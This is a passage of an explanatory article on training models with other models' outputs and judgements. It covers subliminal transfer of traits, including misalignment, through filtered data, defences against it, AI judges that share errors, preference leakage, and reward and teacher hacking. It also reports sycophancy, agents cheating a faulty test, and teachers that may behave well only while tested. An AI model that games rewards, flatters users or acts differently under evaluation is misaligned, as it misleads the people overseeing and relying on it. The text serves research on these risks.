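### One small step towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. It assumes that a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and that training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, a list with one number for each weight.

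1. Give both models the same input. Their outputs now differ by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes.
2. Let the student take one small step to reduce the squared difference between the outputs. The step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a positive number that sets its size and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped.
3. Take the inner product of this step with Δ. It is positive if the two point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in broadly opposite ones.

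Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|²

A square cannot be negative, so the step cannot lead away from the teacher.

Suppose a model has two weights and one output, which rises by 1 per unit of the first weight and by 2 per unit of the second. If the teacher's weights have moved by (0.3, 0.1), its output is higher by 0.5, and the student's step is η × (0.5, 1.0). This step is 45 degrees off the teacher's direction, but its inner product with the teacher's move is 0.25η, which is positive.

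The input can be anything, because it affects only J, the table of derivatives. Suppose the teacher's step, Δ, goes down the slope of some loss, such as one that is low for models that like owls. To a first approximation, the student's step then reduces the same loss or leaves it unchanged. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the product is no longer a square and can have either sign. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, trace the same dependence on shared weights through the layers of an image classifier.

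Under the theorem, the inner product may still be zero or tiny, and the theorem doesn't account for how J changes over the thousands of steps in a large fine-tuning run. It explains the owl result by analogy at best, because that experiment changed only the teacher's prompt and left its weights the same.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested the argument over a full training run, using a small image classifier from Cloud and colleagues' work. The classifier has ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same weights and was trained only on random noise to copy the teacher's spare outputs. It then recognised 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

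The direction that improved copying was almost at right angles to the one that improved digit recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the two aligned slightly on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part from each step, the student copied the spare outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. The whole effect in this small network therefore came from a very weak alignment.

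Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, found that transfer in similar networks first improved and then declined as the teacher moved further from the shared starting point. They also trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals and had the student copy only its outputs for digits. A narrow network passed on about 41% of the confusion, while a small convolutional network passed on almost none.

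### Where the signal is and how the student learns it

In language models, it is also unclear how meaningless numbers can convey something as specific as owls. Amir Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed that this happens because tokens are entangled. A model computes the probabilities of all its tokens from the same internal values, so raising the probability of a particular number may also raise that of "owl". A student that learns to write that number more often would then say "owl" more often.

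Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect survived when they excluded the entangled tokens from training. They point instead to divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions where an owl-loving and a cat-loving teacher would write different next digits. When they left those positions out of the loss, the effect disappeared.

Both accounts concern where the signal is in the data. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how the student turns that signal into a preference. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, its internal state as it processes text, to push its behaviour in some direction. Blank and colleagues calculated the average change that the prompt about a favourite animal made to the teacher's activations, and treated this change as a steering vector.

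Students acquired almost none of the preference when the vector was removed while the teacher wrote its numbers, even though the prompt was still there. They did acquire it when the vector replaced the prompt. Fine-tuning also produced a similar vector in the student. Cancelling that vector removed more than half of the preference, and adding it to an untrained model created a preference there.

On this account, the vector makes the model favour cats, for example, and also shifts its choice of digits in ways that mean nothing to a reader. Filtering removes any mention of cats but leaves the shifted digits. The easiest way for the student to reproduce those digits is to learn the vector, so it also picks up the preference for cats.

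The account also predicts which traits will pass. Across 16 animals, students tended to pick up a preference for those whose vectors worked well on an untrained model (a rank correlation of 0.75). For four animals, including giraffes and frogs, neither the vector nor the training had an effect. Students even learned random vectors, which changed their activations without giving them a recognisable trait. The explanation is incomplete, since cancelling the student's vector left some of the preference in place, and the results for Qwen were less clear after longer training.

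Liu and colleagues add a measure of how much signal each example contains: the log of its probability under the biased prompt minus its average log probability under neutral prompts. A list of numbers that is 5% more likely under the owl prompt scores about 0.05. The average score over everything the teacher writes equals the KL divergence between its biased and neutral outputs (averaged over the neutral prompts), so this average is positive whenever the prompt changes the output at all.

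An individual example's score correlated only weakly with the effect of training on it for one step (0.05 to 0.27). But when Liu and colleagues sorted the examples into ten groups and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps, the group's average score correlated strongly with how far its student moved towards the trait (0.77 to 0.85). Each example contains very little of the signal, which builds up over thousands of them.

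### An effect that is easy to lose

Most experiments on open-weight models use LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits its complexity. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

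The transfer also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student, trained with Qwen's default prompt, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 13% with no prompt. The untrained model mentioned them in 9%. For cats and eagles, applying the correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect.

Blank and colleagues likewise saw no transfer when they trained all the weights of three models. But calling the effect an "artifact" may be too strong. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) trained only the table that converts tokens into numbers, without LoRA on the other layers. This strengthened the effect and produced it in Llama models that had barely shown it before. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the results for GPT-4.1 don't settle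 the matter. A developer who updates every weight may be at less risk, but these experiments used about 10,000 examples, far fewer than commercial distillation does.

### Teachers with a different base model

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, state that subliminal learning does not occur when teacher and student come from different base models. This matches most of what Cloud and colleagues found. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano transmitted traits to GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o transmitted traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. The *Nature* version of Cloud and colleagues' paper therefore allows for base models that are the same "or behaviourally matched".

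Liu and colleagues tried to make number sequences pass traits between different models. For each student, they selected the 10,000 of a teacher's 40,000 sequences that looked most promising according to the student's own probabilities. The table shows how often students of a malicious teacher then gave misaligned answers.

| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
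| Qwen | 45.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma | 0.0% | 0.8% | 8.2% |

The exceptions involve richer data than numbers. Andrew Draganov and colleagues passed traits between different models through answers to a broad range of requests. But as Gisler and colleagues point out, those answers kept some associations with the trait despite filtering, so the trait may have passed partly through the meaning of the answers.

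In another method, by Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues, the teacher scores existing pairs of responses instead of writing new text. The score is how much a prompt describing the trait increases the teacher's preference for the better response, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring pairs. Hu and colleagues used a small OLMo model to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs this way, for either sycophancy or misalignment. DPO training on these pairs strengthened the trait in four unrelated models. The selected text looks unrelated to the trait, but different models presumably respond to the same faint cues in it.

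The rule that hidden traits pass only between models with a shared base therefore holds fairly well for number sequences, but not for natural language in general. Developers who merge specialist models into one student still face a risk when the teachers and student started from the same model, because that is the main condition for passing on hidden traits.

### Paraphrases by a biased teacher

Gisler and colleagues tested whether wording alone can transmit a preference. They prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. Students of the biased teacher named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher did, and eagles 11.1 points more often. The effects for wolves and elephants were between 2 and 3 points, and the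 effect for owls was not significant.

The dolphin-loving teacher then paraphrased sentences such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures". Students trained on its faithful paraphrases still named dolphins 18.1 points more often. For eagles, the rise was 12.8 points. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences had no significant effect, so mentioning the animals was not enough to cause the rise.

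In these experiments, the biased teacher wrote the paraphrases, so the results don't show whether an unbiased model could remove a trait by rewriting the teacher's text.

### Restraining the student

In September 2026, Yanagisawa and colleagues published detailed tests of liminal training, a remedy that some of them had introduced in 2025. It penalises the student for moving away from the original model:

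loss = next-token loss + λ · KL(original ‖ student)

The weight λ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. This lets the student learn the task later, when it seems less likely to acquire the trait.

In tests on five models, teachers with a favourite animal wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. Ordinary fine-tuning on these solutions raised the student's probability of naming that animal by an average of 3.3 points, and liminal training raised it by 0.9. The average gain in mathematics was 23.0 points with ordinary training and 22.2 with liminal training. The difference was larger for Llama 3 8B, which gained 34.8 points with ordinary training and 27.5 with liminal training. Paraphrasing the prompts in the training data often left the trait in place, and freezing the early layers reduced it only partly.

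They also compared different schedules for the penalty, using mathematics solutions written in French. Here the trait, writing in French, was visible in the data, but the aim was for the student to learn the mathematics and still answer English questions in English.

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Answers in French, average over training | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 29.3% |
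| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Penalty in the first pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Liminal training | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Constant penalty | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Penalty in the last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

An early penalty clearly reduces accuracy less than a constant one does. Comparing early and late penalties is less fair, because an average over training includes two passes before the late penalty begins.

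Liminal training did not work in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment. The student still recognised 49% of digits, compared with 55% without the penalty, because it caught up as the penalty faded. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably produce subliminal misalignment in their models, so they could not test the method on it.

Liu and colleagues tested a defence against misalignment. Their method tracks the student's probabilities for a fixed set of answers that indicate the trait, and applies a penalty only when these move outside a narrow band. This cut Qwen's misaligned answers from 29.5% to 6.4% with no loss of accuracy on the number task. An ordinary KL penalty strong enough to achieve the same reduction lowered accuracy by about 12 points. In the animal experiments, the targeted method lowered Llama's accuracy by about 4 points. The method also requires the developer to know which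 trait to look for.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) introduces STIFLE, a method that identifies and blocks a trait without requiring the trait to be specified in advance. It relies on the trait showing up consistently across tasks, so it might miss a backdoor, which changes behaviour only after a particular trigger. The experiments covered only Qwen2.5-7B, with rank-8 LoRA.

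### Filtering by content

Deleting a teacher's bad examples before training works for wrong answers and openly harmful text, because a filter can recognise each bad example by itself. This method is unreliable for hidden traits. A teacher with a preference for owls can pass it on through lists of numbers, and no individual list has anything wrong with it, so a stricter filter of the same kind would not help.

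A better test uses the model's own probabilities. Hu and colleagues showed that, in theory, the prompt that generated a dataset is also the prompt that makes the dataset most predictable. Their method, SALVE, first searches for a prompt made of numbers instead of words that makes the data as predictable as possible. It then has the model put this prompt into words and searches for the wording that fits the data best. In the main experiment, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. SALVE also recovered the trait from datasets that had not changed the student's behaviour, so a dataset that appears safe with one training method may transmit the trait with another. But Hu and colleagues tested only datasets built to contain a hidden trait, and the recovered prompts sometimes included invented details.

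Developers who know which model wrote the data, and how that model was trained and prompted, can also test it for unwanted traits before using its text. Cloud and colleagues warn that these tests may miss a teacher that behaves well only while being tested, and they recommend safety checks that go deeper than behaviour.

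## The teacher as judge, and errors that judge and learner share

The teachers that preferred owls passed on that preference through text they had written. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the student writes and the teacher only judges. The student learns to write whatever the teacher approves, including answers the teacher wrongly marks as good.

### Judging by written principles

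Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests without paying people to label harmful answers. They started with a model that had been trained on human feedback to be helpful, and that would also help with harmful requests.

In a preliminary stage, this model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. It then criticised each answer using a written principle, rewrote it, and repeated the process with other principles. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final versions. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful.

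The fine-tuned model then became the student in the AI feedback stage:

1. The student writes two responses to a prompt.
2. A judge model receives the prompt, both responses and one of 16 principles, chosen at random. One principle asks which response a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
3. The judge chooses A or B, and the training program records the probability it gave to each letter.
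4. The developer trains a reward model on many such comparisons.
5. Reinforcement learning raises the student's score from the reward model.

A developer can replace the last two steps with DPO.

Bai and colleagues got much better results when they recorded the judge's probabilities in step 3 than when they recorded flat verdicts. Suppose the judge gives A 60%, B 20% and the rest to other tokens. Rescaled to add up to 100%, its preference is 75% to 25%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1 points between the two rewards. A flat verdict for A would keep pushing the gap wider without limit. When the judge reasoned in writing first, it put nearly all the probability on one answer every time, so they capped its preferences at 60%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.4. Without the cap, the student's responses became more extreme.

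The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained with human labels for both qualities, at a similar level of helpfulness. The assistant almost never avoided a sensitive question, and usually explained its objection.

The comparison was not quite fair to human feedback. The crowdworkers were told to prefer an explanation over an evasive answer if both were equally harmless, but the labels for the assistant trained on human feedback were collected earlier, when the instructions probably encouraged evasive answers. Some of the new assistant's advantage may come from better instructions, though being able to change the instructions and relabel everything cheaply is also an advantage of AI feedback.

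People still wrote the principles, compared answers for helpfulness and supplied the feedback used to train the starting model. The judge applied a few sentences of human guidance to a huge number of cases.

### From a separate judge to a self-rewarding model

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) found that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback on summarising, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The student improved on its fine-tuned starting point even when the judge was the same size, or was an exact copy of the student before training. This is possible if judging is easier than writing, since a model that often writes mediocre summaries may still pick the better of two.

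They also had the judge score the student's responses directly during reinforcement learning, which worked better than the usual method of training a reward model first. One likely reason is that a reward model learns from the student's early responses and becomes less reliable as the student changes.

The judge in these experiments stayed fixed, but in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues let it change along with the student. Their model wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them itself, and DPO then trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answers to its lowest-scoring ones. The updated model wrote and scored the answers for the next round. Over three rounds, it improved both at following instructions and at judging. It had first learned both tasks from human-written examples, but nothing from outside corrected its scores after that, so a mistake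 that an early version scored too highly could compound over later rounds.

AI feedback is now used for much more than preference labels. Lambert says developers also use the same judging methods for evaluation and for rewards based on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no answer that a program can check. AI judges also help select pretraining data. According to Yang and colleagues, Llama 3 70B rated web pages for educational value, and a classifier trained on those ratings chose which pages to keep in the FineWeb-Edu dataset. Most developers do not disclose their training data, so it is hard to tell how much of a commercial model's training depends on AI judges.

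### When the judge misses the same mistakes

The amount of bad data a judge approves depends on how often its errors fall on the student's mistakes, not just on its overall accuracy. Suppose a student gets 20% of its answers wrong, a judge gives the wrong verdict on 20% of answers, and a developer trains the student on the answers the judge approves. The table compares independent errors with a case in which the judge approves 70% of the student's mistakes.

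| Out of 100 answers | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and approved | 64 | 74 |
| Correct but rejected | 16 | 6 |
| Wrong but approved | 4 | 14 |
| Wrong and rejected | 16 | 6 |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 5.9% | 15.9% |

The judge is right 80 times out of 100 in both columns, so a test of its overall accuracy would not distinguish the two cases. It removes 16 of the 20 mistakes when its errors are independent of the student's, but only 6 when the errors are shared, which leaves the approved data hardly better than the student's unfiltered answers. A developer might prefer the judge that shares the student's errors, because it rejects fewer good answers.

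Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this kind of overlap. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. In the table, the chance that both are wrong rises from 4% to 14%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.625. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between models judging the same true and false claims. At that level, 8 of the 100 answers would be wrong but approved, and mistakes would make up 10.5% of the approved data. The correlation could be higher when a model judges another model's writing, because a fluent argument for a wrong answer may also mislead the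 judge.

### How similar models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. In one set of results, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. In another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random choices.

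Random choice is a lenient baseline, because some wrong options are much more plausible than others, and even unrelated models would tend to choose them. Mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share errors. But neither problem explains why models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on errors more often than others did. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

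The researchers then used some of the models as judges, which marked another model's answer correct if it matched their own. Each judge overestimated less accurate models by crediting mistakes they shared with it. It underestimated more accurate models because it marked them down where they were right and it was wrong, so using it this way in training would penalise a student for surpassing it.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour models that make similar mistakes. They measured similarity by how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would predict:

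similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 80% of the time would both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so we would expect them to agree on 68%. The student and judge with shared errors in the table agree on 88%, which gives a similarity of 0.625. The researchers' full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model favours and how confident it is.

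Nine language models judged written answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But the smaller Qwen model was less accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, where it scored 41% and the Llama model scored 51%. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, and it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

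Models can also learn more from supervisors that are less like them. Goel and colleagues trained students with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors with 1 to 3 billion, fine-tuned for each task. On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, higher than their supervisors' 79.2%. Students gained more on tasks where they and their supervisors made different mistakes, though the correlation between similarity and gain weakened from −0.85 to −0.35 after controlling for the initial gap in accuracy.

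Models seem to make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made mistakes more like those of other models at their level, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and the study doesn't show what causes the correlation.

### Judges that favour their own kind

Judges can also be biased towards a style of writing. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models can recognise their own text and tend to prefer it. A strong model's answers may deserve to win, so the model is biased only if it rates them higher than their quality warrants.

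Excluding a model from judging its own answers does not solve the problem if other models have learned to write like it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the three teachers judge the students against one another.

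The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges, but in only 40% when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, and its win rate with its own teacher as judge is 10 points higher, which is 20% of the average. The leakage score is the mean of this percentage for the two students.

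| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The researchers conclude that leakage is widespread, but every large score involves Gemini. The low scores for GPT-4o and Llama do not prove that those judges are fair. If both are biased toward the same style, their verdicts agree and the score is close to zero, even if people would disagree with both.

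Leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when closely related models from the same two families did the judging, and to 2.8% with older relatives. Leakage increased steadily with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, with no safe threshold. Training the student with DPO on the teacher's preferences produced a leakage score of only 5.2%, so using a model as a judge during training seems to pass on much less of its style than using it as a writer.

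The judges were little better than chance at recognizing their own students' answers. But a small classifier trained for the purpose could identify which of the three teachers a student had learned from with 82% accuracy, so the students had picked up something distinctive. To find out what it was, the researchers had another model rewrite the answers before judging. In one comparison, removing the original style cut leakage from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting cut it to 9.8%.

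Rewriting is not a reliable remedy, however. In a later test against human preferences, paraphrasing the answers slightly increased GPT-4's bias towards models trained on its text, from 17.8 to 18.7 points. An instruction to the judge did not help either. Adjusting the judge's verdicts using a separate set of examples worked best, reducing the bias to 7.3 points. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, where style has less influence on a judge's verdict.

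### Other model families and larger panels

The obvious remedy for shared errors is to choose a judge from a different model family from the learner's. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models of 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Pairs of models judged the same claims. The researchers read each verdict with a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether the model represents a claim as true. The table gives the results for two types of probe.

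| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of errors, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Correlation of errors, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims both models accept, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| False claims both models accept, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Models from different families made less similar errors, but both models in a pair still accepted almost as many of the same false claims. The formula for overlapping errors helps explain this. If both models are wrong 20% of the time, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving one model's error rate, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 6.3%. A developer would so gain little from a judge that is different but less accurate. The best choice also depends on the specific pair of models, since the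 share of false claims that both accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs.

A panel of judges should in theory do better than any pair. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each item was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. To calculate how many independent judges the panel was worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

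effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel has about 2.2 effective votes. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would have only 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, while independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

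Some of these errors may be disagreements. People often differ over whether one sentence follows from another, and models may share an interpretation that most of the annotators did not. The effect on a student being trained to satisfy people is much the same, though, because the panel would reward the models' interpretation.

The best single judge matched the panel on one dataset and beat it on two others, by as much as 6.5 percentage points. But to use the best judge, a developer has to know which one it is, and a panel offers some protection against choosing badly. Kohli uses this to explain why Pat Verga and colleagues (2024) found panels useful, since they had compared panels with an average judge rather than the best one.

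Even much larger panels add little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges had only about two effective votes on the same kind of task. When they compared the spread of the judges' answers with the spread among people, the panel did about as well as two to four randomly chosen annotators.

Choosing the members more carefully did help. In panels of five or seven, the researchers replaced one or two of the most accurate judges, which mostly duplicated one another, with less accurate ones that made different mistakes. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1–1.1 points and a measure of its diversity by 25–56%. Finding such replacements requires items that people have already labelled.

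Voting cannot correct an error that most of the judges make, and the same limit applies when a model's own majority answer serves as the reward. In *STRIVE* (2026), a study of plausibility judgements, all 11 judge configurations failed on the same 5 of 30 items in one category.

A detailed rubric limits what a judge should consider, but different judges can still misread it in the same way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a cheaper, specialised scoring model applying the same rubrics agreed with each other more than with human raters. The language models repeated nearly all of the scoring model's confident errors, even when set to reason at greater length. Both kinds of judge may have read the criteria too literally or missed conventions that the human raters took for granted, but the data do not show which.

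### When the score rises and quality falls

The errors described so far occur in a student's ordinary answers. Reinforcement learning changes those answers and can make a rare error common. The judge's score then keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Bai and colleagues saw this when they trained their assistant for too long. It responded too harshly to harmful prompts and began adding stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies. The reward model presumably gave high scores to replies with a little warmth, so the student learned to add it everywhere.

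The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how this can happen. Suppose that before training, 60% of a student's responses are poor, 39% are good and 1% are stock phrases with no useful content. The judge correctly gives poor responses 0 points and good ones 1, but gives stock phrases 2. Lowering β weakens the penalty and lets the student move further from its starting point.

| Penalty strength β | Judge's average score | Good responses | Stock phrases |
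|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.41 | 39% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 61% | 4% |
| 1/2 | 0.99 | 72% | 14% |
| 1/3 | 1.28 | 63% | 32% |
| 1/5 | 1.79 | 21% | 79% |

The judge's score rises throughout the table, but the share of good responses peaks and then falls below where it started. The judge assessed 99% of the student's original responses correctly, so it would have looked excellent in a test on them. The one kind of response it gets badly wrong was still rare at that point. A judge that slightly favoured agreement would push a student towards flattery in the same way.

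Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) observed the effect in real training. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate its preferences. As they optimised responses against an imitation, the score it gave kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

Developers can stop training early or keep the penalty strong, but they need an outside measure of quality to know when to stop. Bai and colleagues also found that varying the principles made the reward model more robust, and that rewording them to discourage overreaction seemed to help. They suggest collecting new comparisons as the student changes, so that the reward model learns from the responses it has to score. But if the same AI judge supplies these comparisons, it will score the stock phrases as highly as before.

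### Copying a flawed teacher too closely

Distillation has a similar problem, since a teacher's probabilities only approximate what the developer wants. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* by adapting the design with a gold reward model. An oracle model defined the right answers. They trained a teacher on the oracle's responses, then trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities, so they could measure the student's distance from both the teacher and the oracle.

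They define teacher hacking as a student getting closer to its teacher while moving away from the oracle. This happened when they trained a small student on a fixed set of the teacher's summaries of news articles, going through the set as many as 50 times. At first, the student moved closer to both models. Later, it kept getting closer to the teacher on new articles but moved away from the oracle.

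Teacher hacking did not appear when the teacher or the student wrote new responses throughout training. The same imperfect teacher was used each time, so its flaws alone cannot explain the hacking, and repeatedly training on a limited set of examples must have been a large part of the cause. On-policy distillation should therefore be less vulnerable, although the student can still learn the teacher's ordinary mistakes.

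Developers who need a fixed dataset can limit training to one to three passes, which prevented the problem in these experiments. More varied prompts also helped. For the same total number of responses, using a fifth of the prompts with five responses to each made the problem worse. Adding two or three responses per prompt without reducing the number of prompts made it less severe.

A developer has no oracle in ordinary training, but the student's distance from the teacher may be a sign of teacher hacking. When the student trained on new responses, this distance fell along a straight line on logarithmic scales. When it trained on the fixed dataset, the distance departed from that line at about the time teacher hacking began.

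### Checks that don't share the judge's errors

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those verdicts are consistent. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check caught 30–78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts, depending on the dataset.

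Grounded checks, such as running a program, can also have errors, as with the faulty test that agents cheated to pass. But a developer can inspect and repair a test much more easily than a model's judgement. For code, it makes sense to let tests decide whether a solution works and to use a judge only for qualities such as readability.

Other tasks need people, and a small number of human checks can be informative if they include answers the judge approved. In the example with shared errors, the student and judge disagree about 12 of the 100 answers. A developer who asks people to review only these disagreements will find none of the 14 mistakes that the judge approved. A random sample of 100 approved answers would contain about 16 mistakes, compared with about 6 if the errors were independent. A sample of that size is usually enough to tell shared errors from independent ones, and would cost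 $100 to $1,000 at $1 to $10 per judgement.

Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each judge's errors separately for each model it evaluates, because a judge that is reliable for one model may be lenient towards another. Human labels can also be used to correct the judge's estimates. However, Kohli cites a proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, this correction can at most halve the number of true labels needed.

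## Sycophancy: how learners come to agree too much

A judge with a slight preference for agreement can teach a student to be sycophantic, which means to agree with or flatter someone at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The other person may be right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only "inappropriate agreement", in which a model endorses a claim it should have corrected or qualified.

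Students can also learn sycophancy from a teacher's example answers. In a conversation, a sycophantic teacher may give in when the student is wrong.

### Echoing, yielding and reassuring

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three existing tests that measure quite different behaviours.

Ethan Perez and colleagues designed a test of whether a model echoes a user's opinions. The user gives a short biography that includes a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks which of two positions the model supports. A model that sides with the user half the time counts as neutral.

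SycEval, by Aaron Fanous and colleagues, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user proposes a wrong one. The user sometimes claims to be an expert or cites an invented paper.

ELEPHANT, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, tests whether a model protects the user's self-image. The model gives advice on personal problems, and a judge model checks whether the reply offers emotional validation, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. People offered validation in 19% of their replies to the same open-ended questions, while the three finished models that Yang and colleagues tested did so in 61–89%.

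Another part of ELEPHANT presents the same quarrel from each side. In 99.7% of cases, one model, Tülu 3, told both parties that they were not at fault. But it also told the writer this in 99.4% of a separate set of posts where an online community had blamed the writer, so it may give that verdict whatever the story.

A low score on such tests doesn't always mean good judgement. A student that never changed its answers would score zero on SycEval, but nobody could correct it. It helps to compare how often a model gives up right answers with how often it gives up wrong ones. Tülu 3 switched to a wrong answer after 46% of challenges to right answers, and to a right answer after 76% of challenges to wrong ones. For OLMo 3 the figures were 68% and 72%, so it switched almost as often when the user was wrong as when the user was right.

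### How rewards increase agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on a reward makes a model agree more. Their paper, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but the same mathematics applies when the judge is a model.

Suppose a user states something false. Before training, half of the student's responses agree and half correct the user, but agreeing responses earn 0.5 more reward. If the strength of the KL penalty, β, is 0.25, the best policy has odds of agreeing that are exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4, times the original odds. The share of responses that agree rises from 50% to 88%. A reward gap of 0.5 corresponds to judges preferring the agreeing response in only 62% of comparisons, so training can turn a mild preference among judges into a strong tendency to agree.

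In general, if p is the share of responses that agree before training, then

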